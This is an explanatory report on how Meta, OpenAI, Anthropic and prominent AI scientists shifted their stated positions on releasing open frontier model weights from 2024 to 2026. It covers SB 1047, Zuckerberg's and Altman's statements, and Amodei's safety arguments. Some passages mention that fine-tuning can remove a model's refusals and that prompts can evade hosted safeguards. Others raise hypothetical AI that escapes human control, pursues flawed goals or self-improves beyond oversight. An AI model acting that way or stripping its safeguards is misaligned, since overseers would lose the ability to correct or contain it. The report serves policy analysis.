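# How AI companies and scientists changed their positions on open frontier weights in 2025

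## Open model weights and the two sides before 2025

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. AI companies, scientists and governments have argued for several years over whether developers should release the weights of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Meta, the owner of Facebook, was the best-known company in favour of release. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic did not release the weights of their leading models. The division blurred in 2025, when Meta announced that it would be careful about what it released and OpenAI released an open-weight model. Whether either company really changed its position depends on where it stood before, and the earlier positions did not divide neatly into open and closed.

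### Weights, and what a holder can do with them

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations, and its weights are the numbers used in those calculations. The developer sets the weights during training by running many examples through the model and adjusting the numbers to improve the outputs. The weights are stored in computer files, and anyone who has the files can run the model.

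A holder can run the model on a private machine or on rented servers, so a hospital or a bank can use it without sending anyone's records to the developer. The holder can also change the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training to alter a finished model's behaviour or skills, might teach it a language that the original training neglected. Other methods shrink the model to fit smaller hardware or merge it with another one. All of this costs far less than training a model from scratch. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, put the computing cost of training Meta's Llama 2 series at around $6 million, which a user who downloads the weights does not have to pay. But fine-tuning can also remove the refusals that a developer trained into the model. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that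 reported on open weights in 2024, pointed out in its *Background* that whoever does this can then pass the altered copy on.

The weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers, and users reach the model through a website or an API, an interface through which other software sends requests. The developer can filter requests and answers, watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. OpenAI (2024) reported in a submission to NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. If the hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own hardware, and OpenAI would not have seen their activity.

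Publication is also permanent, because a developer can take the files off a distribution site but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The French company Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

The contrast with hosted models has limits. Users get around hosted models' safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, and some developers sell fine-tuning of hosted models, which can also weaken the safeguards. Very large open models usually need data-centre hardware, and the companies that rent it out could monitor its use to some extent.

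Companies often call open-weight models "open source", though they usually are not in the strict sense. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has one for AI. It requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also publish the complete training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. An open-weight model can come without the code or the data information, and its licence can forbid some uses. Outside researchers cannot tell from the weights alone whether a model passed a test because the answers were in its training data. They also need to know what the training data were.

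### Marginal and absolute risk

Suppose a town has twenty shops that sell kitchen knives, and another opens. The new shop's absolute risk is the total danger from the knives it sells, regardless of what else is available. Its marginal risk is the danger it adds, which is almost nothing because anyone who wants a knife can already buy one next door. In a town without any knives, the same shop would have the same absolute risk but a far higher marginal risk.

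Most of the 2024 argument about open weights was about marginal risk, the harm that open models add to what already happens without them. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to estimate it. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, establishes how much of that harm already happens without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added harm, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse this way and found the analysis incomplete in six. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because fine-tuned open models had made such images easy for amateurs to produce and the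 models could run on a phone. These judgements were about the models of early 2024, and they expected the answers to change as capabilities grew.

The difficulty with marginal risk is the baseline. If every developer compares its new model only with the most dangerous one already out, each can truthfully report a small increase in risk even as the total risk grows much larger. NTIA adopted the marginal approach but cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems elsewhere does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe model. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive too late.

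### The argument for openness and the argument for restriction

Supporters of open weights wanted outside scrutiny, competition and a wider spread of power over AI. Sayash Kapoor and 24 co-authors, including employees of Meta, GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, made one of the most careful cases in "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models". They argued that researchers who have the weights can study a model's internals and repeat each other's experiments, which is hard when a company retires its hosted models every year or so. Firms that cannot afford to train a large model can build products on an open one. Users can also change what an open model will and will not say, a decision that the developer of a closed model makes alone. The paper acknowledges that open developers do not normally see how people use their models, so they may improve them more slowly, and that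 open weights do not make the market for AI chips less concentrated.

Meta argued in its submission to NTIA that the broad availability of American open models served the US national interest, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended open release in a public letter that July. The data company Databricks told NTIA that developers should be free to release weights "even at the frontier level". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned against claims about danger made by AI companies that wanted protection from competitors. Suspicion of commercial motives ran through the whole dispute, and it also applied to Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups that benefit from free models.

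Supporters of restriction argued that open weights could be misused and that their release could not be undone. A developer that underestimates a model can correct the mistake only if it hasn't published the weights, so it has to anticipate how others will use the model before releasing them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument at a US Senate hearing in July 2023. According to the account published by Senator Blumenthal's office, he called the scaling-up of open-source models "a very dangerous path" and said that once a developer lets a model go, it is "entirely out of your hands". At the same hearing, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, asked for careful evaluation of future models before release.

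Neither Amodei nor Bengio was asking there for a general ban. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In practice, Anthropic hosted its own Claude models without releasing their weights.

Before 2025, OpenAI had released the weights of some models and withheld others. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages, watched for misuse, saw little, and published the full weights. In 2020 it put the much stronger GPT-3 behind an API, saying that the income would pay for research and that a hosted model was easier to correct if people abused it. It kept releasing the weights of smaller specialised models, such as its speech recogniser Whisper. In March 2024 OpenAI told NTIA that "the best American AI ecosystem will include both" open and hosted releases.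 It also wrote that a developer planning to release weights should first test what a malicious user could turn the model into, including by fine-tuning. If the test showed severe danger, OpenAI argued, the developer could not count on built-in safeguards, because users could remove them. Society would have to prepare instead, for example by giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to the model or by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

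The two sides agreed on a good deal. Kapoor and colleagues also called the release of weights irreversible, and OpenAI also praised open models. They disagreed about which models to worry about. Advocates of openness mostly reasoned from existing systems, for which there was little evidence of added harm, while advocates of caution reasoned from the systems they expected next. In July 2024, the US government took a position closer to that of the advocates of openness. After weighing restrictions against continued monitoring and outright promotion, NTIA advised against restricting open weights at that stage in its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*.

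### The fight over SB 1047

The disagreement reached California's legislature in February 2024, when state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. The final text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, test for "critical harm" before release, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Critical harm included harm from mass-casualty weapons and from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

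The bill set the same rules for open and hosted models, but they were harder on developers of open ones because the duty of care extended to copies and to many modified versions. The required tests had to account for later modification, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. A company that hosts its model can largely prevent both, but one that publishes weights would have had to show reasonable care over changes it could neither see nor stop. Critics feared that this liability would lead Meta to stop releasing weights, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported from a sceptical meeting at the start-up investor Y Combinator.

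Wiener's bill did make allowances for open models. It required developers to be able to shut down only the copies of a model that they controlled, which exempted downloaded copies. It also had its own marginal-risk test, which excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But other models covered by the bill did not count as "elsewhere", so a company could not have defended a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's model.

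None of this satisfied the advocates of openness. In a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of safety tests that had no benchmarks. Wiener answered that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told Fortune (2024) that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI, but that this bill was not one of them. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) were milder in their criticism and asked Wiener to change the bill to protect open-source developers.

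On the other side, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, but LeCun opposed the bill.

The companies were less neatly divided. On 21 August 2024, after Wiener had amended the bill, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain of this. On the same day OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill, so the best-known closed developer and Meta were both against it. Their reasons differed. OpenAI wanted federal rules instead of state ones, and its letter had only one sentence on open models, which said that federal authorities were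 best placed to manage the trade-offs. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the company had not criticised a single provision of the bill.

The legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller ones turned out just as dangerous. Meta and its allies got the result they wanted, but the veto message does not mention open weights, and its reasons had little to do with their argument. Newsom also said that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

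### Convergence, hardening and how to tell

In this report, convergence means that the statements, rules or conduct of former opponents become more alike, and hardening means that a party restates or tightens its existing position. Both can happen at once. Two companies may converge while the scientists who once spoke for either side harden their positions, and a single company may soften its language without changing what it releases. The report measures change from the end of 2024, just before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025. From that starting point, an open-weight language model from OpenAI would be a bigger change in the company's conduct than in its declared policy, which had always allowed for open releases.

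That example is also a reason to look at more than one kind of evidence. Statements are easy to make, and the speaker is often addressing investors, regulators or recruits. Written safety rules are stronger evidence because outsiders can compare them with what a company does, but the company can change them. OpenAI told NTIA in 2024 that it was still "constantly iterating" on the details of its own rules.

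A company's releases are the hardest evidence of its position to fake, but they may also be the hardest to interpret. OpenAI itself observed that companies publish weights to build their brand, help with recruiting, and attract outside developers who will improve their technology. Its decision to keep GPT-3 behind an API served both its income and its safety policy, and the decision alone doesn't show how much each mattered.

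## What Zuckerberg and Altman said about releasing weights

In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who had argued for open models, urged caution about them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expressed regret about keeping his company's models closed. The press reported that both had changed their minds, but their exact words support a weaker claim. Zuckerberg had attached conditions to open release well before 2025, and Altman presented his regret as a personal opinion that some of his colleagues did not share.

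### Zuckerberg's position in 2024

Zuckerberg made his best-known defence of open models in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", a public letter published in July 2024. In passages that Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quoted a year later, he wrote that "open source AI will be safer than the alternatives". He reasoned that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can keep criminals in check because they can run the models on far more computers. He also thought Meta was giving up little, because publishing any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage" in such a competitive field and Meta, unlike the closed developers, did not depend on selling access to its models.

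Zuckerberg had been more guarded three months earlier. In April 2024 he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do". He said Meta would not release a model if it showed "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and the company felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. Patel asked what such a change might look like. Zuckerberg found it hard to answer in the abstract, but said the question was which harmful behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate. Patel then pointed out that if the mitigation is fine-tuning, anyone with the weights can undo it. "That's true," Zuckerberg said, but he was more worried about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI" while everyone else had something weaker.

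He also had a commercial condition. Patel asked whether Meta would open a model that had cost $10 billion to develop if it was perfectly safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg replied. He expected it to help, since Meta would save billions of dollars if outside developers found a way to run the models 10% more cheaply. But if the model became "more of the product itself", he said, opening it would be "a trickier economic calculation". He didn't think Meta had reached that point.

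Before the July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg had already said that Meta would publish a model only if doing so was responsible and good for Meta. His position therefore changed less in 2025 than a comparison with the letter alone would suggest.

### The superintelligence letter and the earnings call

Zuckerberg's next major statement on openness was Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of about 600 words dated 30 July 2025. Most of it is about giving each person a superintelligent assistant, a hypothetical AI that would surpass people at nearly everything. One paragraph of four sentences discusses open source. Zuckerberg wrote there that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared "as broadly as possible", that it "will raise novel safety concerns", and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", before returning to the need to empower people.

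The passage drew a lot of comment, but it was vague. Zuckerberg didn't explain which concerns were novel, or whether he meant people misusing an AI or an AI escaping human control. He gave no capability, test score or date at which Meta would start to withhold weights, and he didn't mention Llama, Meta's family of open models. He tied the concerns to superintelligence, which he described as "now in sight", so the passage didn't commit Meta to anything about its next release. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, counted among the risks he had named that AI might become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". But that phrase comes from the following paragraph, which is about the purposes people might choose for superintelligence, not the release of weights.

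On Meta's quarterly earnings call the same day, JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked whether Zuckerberg's thinking on open source had changed. "I don't think that our thinking has particularly changed on this," Zuckerberg answered, according to Meta's transcript (Meta, 2025). He said Meta had always opened some of its models and kept others back, and he expected it to keep sharing leading open models. But he also gave reasons it might share less. Some models were getting so big that few outsiders could use them, and publishing those might be "really just primarily helping competitors". Real superintelligence would also bring "a whole different set of safety concerns".

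Engadget found Zuckerberg's July 2025 statement "notably different" from his 2024 letter and suspected that he was preparing to make Meta less open. Nolan also saw a shift, but noted that Zuckerberg had left room for one on a podcast the year before. In principle, his position had not changed, since he had already said in April 2024 that Meta might withhold a model.

Zuckerberg's appeal to Meta's history is less convincing. In 2024, his example to Patel of what Meta kept private was the code for Instagram, a finished product. Meta usually opened the infrastructure underneath its products, and he put Llama in that category. Instagram's code is therefore a weak precedent for keeping a flagship language model private. His reply on the call was accurate but avoided the more interesting part of Anmuth's question.

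Zuckerberg's reasons had changed more than his principle. He cited safety as a reason to publish weights in his 2024 letter, but as a reason for care in the 2025 letter. In 2024 he had also seen little harm in rivals getting Meta's models, but on the call he worried about helping them. His point about size is also hard to reconcile with what he said in his second appearance on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in spring 2025. He said "the whole value" of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, lay in distilling it, which means training a smaller model to reproduce its abilities. He estimated that a distilled model could keep 90 or 95% of the intelligence at a tenth of the size. If so, the weights of a huge model are useful to many people who could never run it day to day.

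In the letter and the call, Zuckerberg kept his old rule but expected to withhold more weights under it. This change falls short of a reversal, and the safety concerns he stated explain only part of it.

### Balance of power in the 2026 essay

A year later, Zuckerberg was again arguing for openness on safety grounds. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026, he proposed three principles for superintelligence, including "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He also set out these principles in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*.

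He argued that people want different and often conflicting things, so a single AI would have to favour some people over others however well its makers designed it. "There is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence," he wrote. He thought safety would have to come from many AI systems working for different people and institutions and keeping each other in check, as competing businesses and the branches of a government do. In his example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He made the same argument about computer security, where a lone attacker with superintelligence could break into almost anything, while wide access would let everyone repair their systems.

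Zuckerberg accepted that releasing capable models carries risks, but wrote that "the most dangerous scenario" would be leading labs "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". He expected defenders to have more computing power than criminals and sometimes better models, as he had argued in his 2024 letter. In April 2024 he had told Patel that concentrated AI could be "as dangerous as it being widespread", but by 2026 he considered concentration the greater danger.

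The argument is most persuasive for computer security, where defenders can use the same tool to find a flaw and fix it. Biology is a harder case. When Patel asked in 2024 what would happen if bioweapons did not work like software, Zuckerberg admitted, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that". In the essay, he wrote that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have seldom caused a serious problem. He wanted governments to control the physical materials and speed up the approval of cures. If harmful cases began to appear, he wrote, "we should adjust our strategy", though Meta could not recall weights it had already published.

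Zuckerberg also warned that an AI that improves its own efficiency might get a hundred times as much intelligence out of the same electricity, and that a lab with a small share of the world's computers could then overpower everyone else combined. He proposed that Meta and other willing companies build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals. But he also wrote that any lab which gives too little computing power to self-improvement "will inherently fall behind", so these companies would always have a reason to break the arrangement.

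The technology newsletter Platformer objected that Zuckerberg was redefining AI safety as a matter of who holds power, when the urgent question was whether anyone could control the systems. This objection is mostly fair. Zuckerberg did want labs to watch self-improving systems closely and to coordinate if they saw harmful behaviour. But he also wrote that an AI directing its own goals "is not inherently harmful by itself" as long as the balance favours people, and he didn't explain how people would keep that balance against a system they couldn't control. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, went further, telling reporters that governments should bring about a pause in its development, according to Fortune (2026).

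In the essay, Zuckerberg commits to less on open weights than his theme suggests. By delivering superintelligence to everyone, he mostly meant free or cheap agents that Meta would run, so their users would still depend on Meta. If dispersed power is the foundation of safety, that is a strong reason to publish the weights of the best models, but Zuckerberg promised only that "we will resume releasing some open source models soon". Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta began that day with Muse Glimmer and promised a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

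On the 2025 call, Zuckerberg had said he expected Meta to "continue" sharing leading open models. By using the word "resume" in the essay, he acknowledged that it had stopped. His explanation was that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, was "up and running". He did not attribute the gap to the novel safety concerns raised in the 2025 letter, or claim that Meta had since resolved them.

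### Altman from regret to release

Altman's tone began to change in a Reddit question-and-answer session on 31 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 made headlines worldwide. A user asked about releasing model weights and publishing research. Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing it and wrote, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". He added that the company needed "a different open source strategy", but that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view" and it was "not our current highest priority" (full answer in Willison, 2025).

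Headlines usually left out the caveats at the end of Altman's answer. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) included both in the article, but its title presented his personal opinion as a plain statement about the company. Altman did not say why being closed had been wrong, or which models OpenAI should have opened. When asked in the same session whether DeepSeek had changed his plans, he called R1 "a very good model" and predicted that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years".

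Two months later, on 31 March, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model within months, its first since GPT-2. The Japanese technology site ASCII.jp (2025) noted that he repeated the promise at the TED conference and before a US Senate committee. He also criticised Meta, whose Llama licence required services with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and wrote that OpenAI would not "do anything silly" of that kind.

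Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, described the announcement as an apparent about-face. OpenAI's stated views had changed less than its actions. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote the same day that the United States needed "a balance between open and closed models", and that the closed ones had safeguards against misuse. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at Databricks, told Goldman that OpenAI was "talking out of both sides". That may be fair, but OpenAI's position was at least a year old. It had told NTIA in March 2024 that America needed both kinds of release.

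Zuckerberg was sceptical too. On his second visit to Patel's podcast that spring, he wondered whether the companies now taking up open source were only "dabbling", though he did not name OpenAI. He said they had "already showed their revealed preference", meaning that their earlier choices were a better guide to what they wanted than their new announcements. He worried that they would abandon open source if Meta did.

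Altman then delayed the model twice. On 10 June he wrote on X that people should "expect it later this summer but not June", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025). He said the research team had done "something unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time. He did not say in the post what it was or mention safety.

Altman gave a different reason for the July delay. OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following week, but he wrote that "we need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and that he did not know how long this would take. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, adding that this was new for OpenAI. Gizmodo (2025) dates the post to 11 July and BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* dates it to 12 July, probably because he posted on Friday evening, 11 July, in California, when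 it was already Saturday further east. Aidan Clark, who worked on the model at OpenAI, also wrote that "This one can't be deprecated," meaning retired, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

OpenAI released the model on Tuesday 5 August, Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*. The release came 25 days after the second delay and met Altman's June promise of a summer launch.

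Altman's July warning that released weights cannot be recalled echoed Dario Amodei's to the Senate in 2023, and the extra tests were in line with OpenAI's advice to NTIA. Altman moved towards Meta's practice of releasing weights but kept the closed developers' reason for caution. His caution was also more specific than Zuckerberg's, because it delayed the launch of one nearly finished model, while Zuckerberg's letter that month concerned systems that did not yet exist.

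### How much the statements can settle

Public statements show what an executive was willing to say on a given date, and outsiders can check them later against what the company did. Altman's March announcement named a kind of model and a rough deadline, and OpenAI delivered the model. In July 2025, Zuckerberg said he expected Meta to continue sharing leading open models, but his own essay shows that the sharing lapsed for a time.

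Zuckerberg had not broken a promise, though. Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) shows that before he spoke, the company's director of investor relations read out the usual legal warning. Actual results might differ from what the executives said, and Meta would "undertake no obligation to update any forward-looking statement". Every large American company reads out something similar, so the warning reveals nothing specific about Meta's plans for open models, but it fairly describes how little "I would expect" commits a speaker to.

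Zuckerberg is Meta's controlling shareholder, so what he says about open models is close to company policy, at least until he changes it. Yann LeCun told Fortune (2024) that Zuckerberg personally made the final decision to open Llama 2 in 2023, after hearing from people on every side. In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that nobody should be the "sole decision-maker" on such questions and gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. Altman's Reddit answer carried less authority because he had said that colleagues disagreed.

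Motives are much harder to establish. On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg gave the general public one reason for holding models back, safety. A few hours later he gave investors three reasons, with safety last. All three may have been sincere, but each audience heard a reason it was likely to accept, and it is impossible to tell from his words alone which would have decided the matter if they had conflicted. Altman's motive for the July delay is also hard to establish, because a delay for extra safety tests would look the same from outside as one for unfinished engineering.

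The vaguest statements are the least useful as evidence, because nothing a company does can contradict them. Zuckerberg could have called Meta careful whether it published every model it made after July 2025 or none. Patel raised this problem in April 2024, when he told Zuckerberg that he wished Meta would write down the "concrete thing" that would rule out an open release, so that people would know what to expect. Zuckerberg called it "a fair point on the existential risk side", but said that Meta was concentrating on more ordinary harms such as violence and fraud. Meta did publish thresholds in February 2025, but Zuckerberg's letter that July did not mention them.

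## What other developers and AI scientists said

In 2025, Zuckerberg and Altman each adopted some of the other side's arguments. Scientists and rival developers who had already been debating open weights changed their positions less. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng continued to defend openness, and Geoffrey Hinton continued to warn against it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic kept his safety objection while arguing that openness made little difference to competition. The critics' proposed remedies changed the most. Hinton had called for a ban on open release in 2024, but by late 2026 he was endorsing other measures.

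### LeCun's reading of DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Goldman (2025), in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*, reported that it rivalled OpenAI's o1 and that DeepSeek claimed to have built it for far less money. Investors sold technology shares in a panic, which LeCun called a "major misunderstanding", according to Capacity Media's *Meta's AI chief*. In a post quoted in ITPro's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek has Silicon Valley flustered*, he wrote that the correct reading was that "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones", not that China was overtaking the United States. DeepSeek had built on published work, including Meta's Llama models and PyTorch programming library, and others could now build on DeepSeek's work because it was published too.

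LeCun was right that published work helps other developers, but "surpassing" was an overstatement, because R1 had only roughly matched a leading closed model. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones, a gap it describes as steady over several years. DeepSeek may also have benefited from its closed rivals' models. In *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, a 2025 episode of the One Decision podcast, Hinton said that models like DeepSeek's were "probably trained by distillation from larger models". If those larger models were proprietary, R1 is a poor example of open development succeeding on its own.

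In November 2025 LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would build AI able to understand the physical world. Meta lost its best-known scientific advocate of openness, but he gave a research reason for leaving, so his departure is not evidence of a quarrel over weights. If anything, his views on regulation had hardened. That same month he told US senator Chris Murphy on X that people seeking regulatory capture were using dubious studies to scare the public so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

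### Amodei's "red herring"

Amodei drew the opposite lesson from R1. "I don't think it mattered that DeepSeek is open source," he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in a podcast interview released on 30 July 2025, the day of Zuckerberg's superintelligence letter. Kantrowitz asked whether customers might drop Anthropic once open models got good enough. Amodei replied that he had always seen open source as "a red herring", and that when a new model came out, he asked only whether it was better than Anthropic's at the tasks that mattered (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025).

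Amodei argued that the benefits of open source don't "quite work in the same way" in AI, because people can read the source code of ordinary software but "can't see inside the model". Much of the usual benefit comes from many people adding to the same code, which he thought did not carry over well to weights. He added that an open model is not free, since someone has to pay for the computers to run it and make it fast, and that customers could get many of the benefits of holding the weights from a hosted model, because cloud services increasingly let them fine-tune one. Fortune (2025) summarised this as a claim that there can be no such thing as open-source AI development, which is stronger than what he said.

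Amodei's premise is correct. A week before his interview came out, Hinton explained on the One Decision podcast that a programmer can change how ordinary software behaves by editing a few lines, whereas a neural network derives its knowledge from data. Nobody can open a file of weights, find the faulty line and send the developer a correction. Some advocates of openness agree that weights alone are not enough. Amodei concluded that openness was the wrong thing to look at, but Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) calls for more of it, in the form of truly open-source models for science and society.

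Weights are useful to the people who download them, even if they can't read them like code. In 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, released two open-weight models that "anyone can own, run, and customize", according to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Developers also build on each other's weights. Alongside R1, DeepSeek published smaller models that it had made by training Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers.

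Amodei partly conceded the point about studying models when he told Kantrowitz that Anthropic was looking at ways to let customers examine a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. Customers would then have some of the same tools as someone who holds the weights, but only for as long as Anthropic chose to provide them. Kantrowitz had opened the interview with an example of this danger, Anthropic's decision to cut off the coding company Windsurf from its best models after learning that OpenAI was going to buy it. Anthropic could not have cut off a company that had downloaded the weights.

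The advocates have the better argument on this question. Running a model costs money, but any firm with enough hardware can offer the same open model and compete on price, while Anthropic decides who may sell Claude. Amodei was right that a weak model is no threat to Anthropic just because it is open. But once an open model can replace Claude at some task, its openness affects both the price and who controls the supply.

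### Amodei on safety

Amodei's "red herring" remark was about business. He set out his view of safety separately in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the best American ones. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions, and Axios called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

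In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei said his main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for conquest or repression. He wrote that whether it released the weights was "irrelevant" to that fear, and that the most dangerous model might be one a government trained in secret for its own army. His second fear was that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would have seriously flawed goals. For these risks, he thought open weights could be riskier than hosted models, for the reasons closed developers had long given.

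But he opposed the ban, because the people likely to misuse a model "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and wrote that these tests should be used to determine whether open models posed an increased risk. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His tone was milder than in his 2023 Senate testimony, but his reasons had not changed.

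Amodei agreed with the letter's signatories that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. He disagreed with their claim, reported in TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*, that open models can improve safety and cybersecurity. He thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years even if everything went well.

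The best objection to Amodei's proposal is that, as with SB 1047, the same rules would be harder on developers of open models. Amodei acknowledged that the tests would only work if they were global, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree. He thought it might, since China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. If it didn't, the rules would hold back American open models while people could still download Chinese ones.

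His fellow Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described a wider problem that month in *Import AI 465*. Clark (2026) wrote that most ideas about AI safety and policy "rest on control", meaning that they assume a few companies have proprietary models in which someone can intervene. That assumption becomes weaker as freely available models improve.

Thinking Machines Lab's policy is closer to Amodei's than the two companies' commercial positions would suggest. The company accepts that release is irreversible, tests its models first, and considers whether the world is ready for them. If it has doubts, it prefers to release in stages. It is also researching whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. In his statement, Amodei cites similar work by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio as a promising way to make open models safer. If either effort succeeds, developers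 could publish a capable model without its most dangerous knowledge, which would resolve much of the dispute over misuse.

Thinking Machines Lab and Amodei still disagree about whether open weights spread power. Thinking Machines Lab values open weights because they "put AI development in many hands". Amodei accepted in August 2026 that AI tends to concentrate power, but thought that open weights merely shift it to whoever has the most chips, according to Fortune (2026). This is a fair answer to anyone who expects open weights to make everyone equal, but a less convincing reason to be indifferent to whether weights are open, because far more organisations can afford to run a large model than to train one.

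### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton has been a blunt critic of open weights. In February 2024 he compared open-sourcing big models to being able "to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024, *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*). He didn't think anyone could slow AI down, so he wanted regulators to stop companies from open-sourcing large language models, which bad actors could fine-tune. In an interview after he won the Nobel Prize in Physics that year, he called releasing large models' weights "crazy" and said he feared it would make it easier for one person to design something like Covid (Nobel Prize, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*).

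Geoffrey Hinton did not soften his position on open weights in 2025. Techmeme's *Geoffrey Hinton fears AI companies are under-investing in safety research* (2025), a summary of his CBS interview that April, lists the sharing of weights among his fears. By August 2026 he seemed more resigned. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he was still sceptical of open weights but acknowledged how common they had become, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Advocate for Openness Amid Safety Concerns* (2026).

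Hinton talked there about regulation in general, comparing it to a steering wheel rather than a brake. In October he and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body on AI containment. According to Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, the body would keep a record of failures and set containment standards for models that can hack. Hinton may still want the ban he called for in 2024, but he was now campaigning for other measures.

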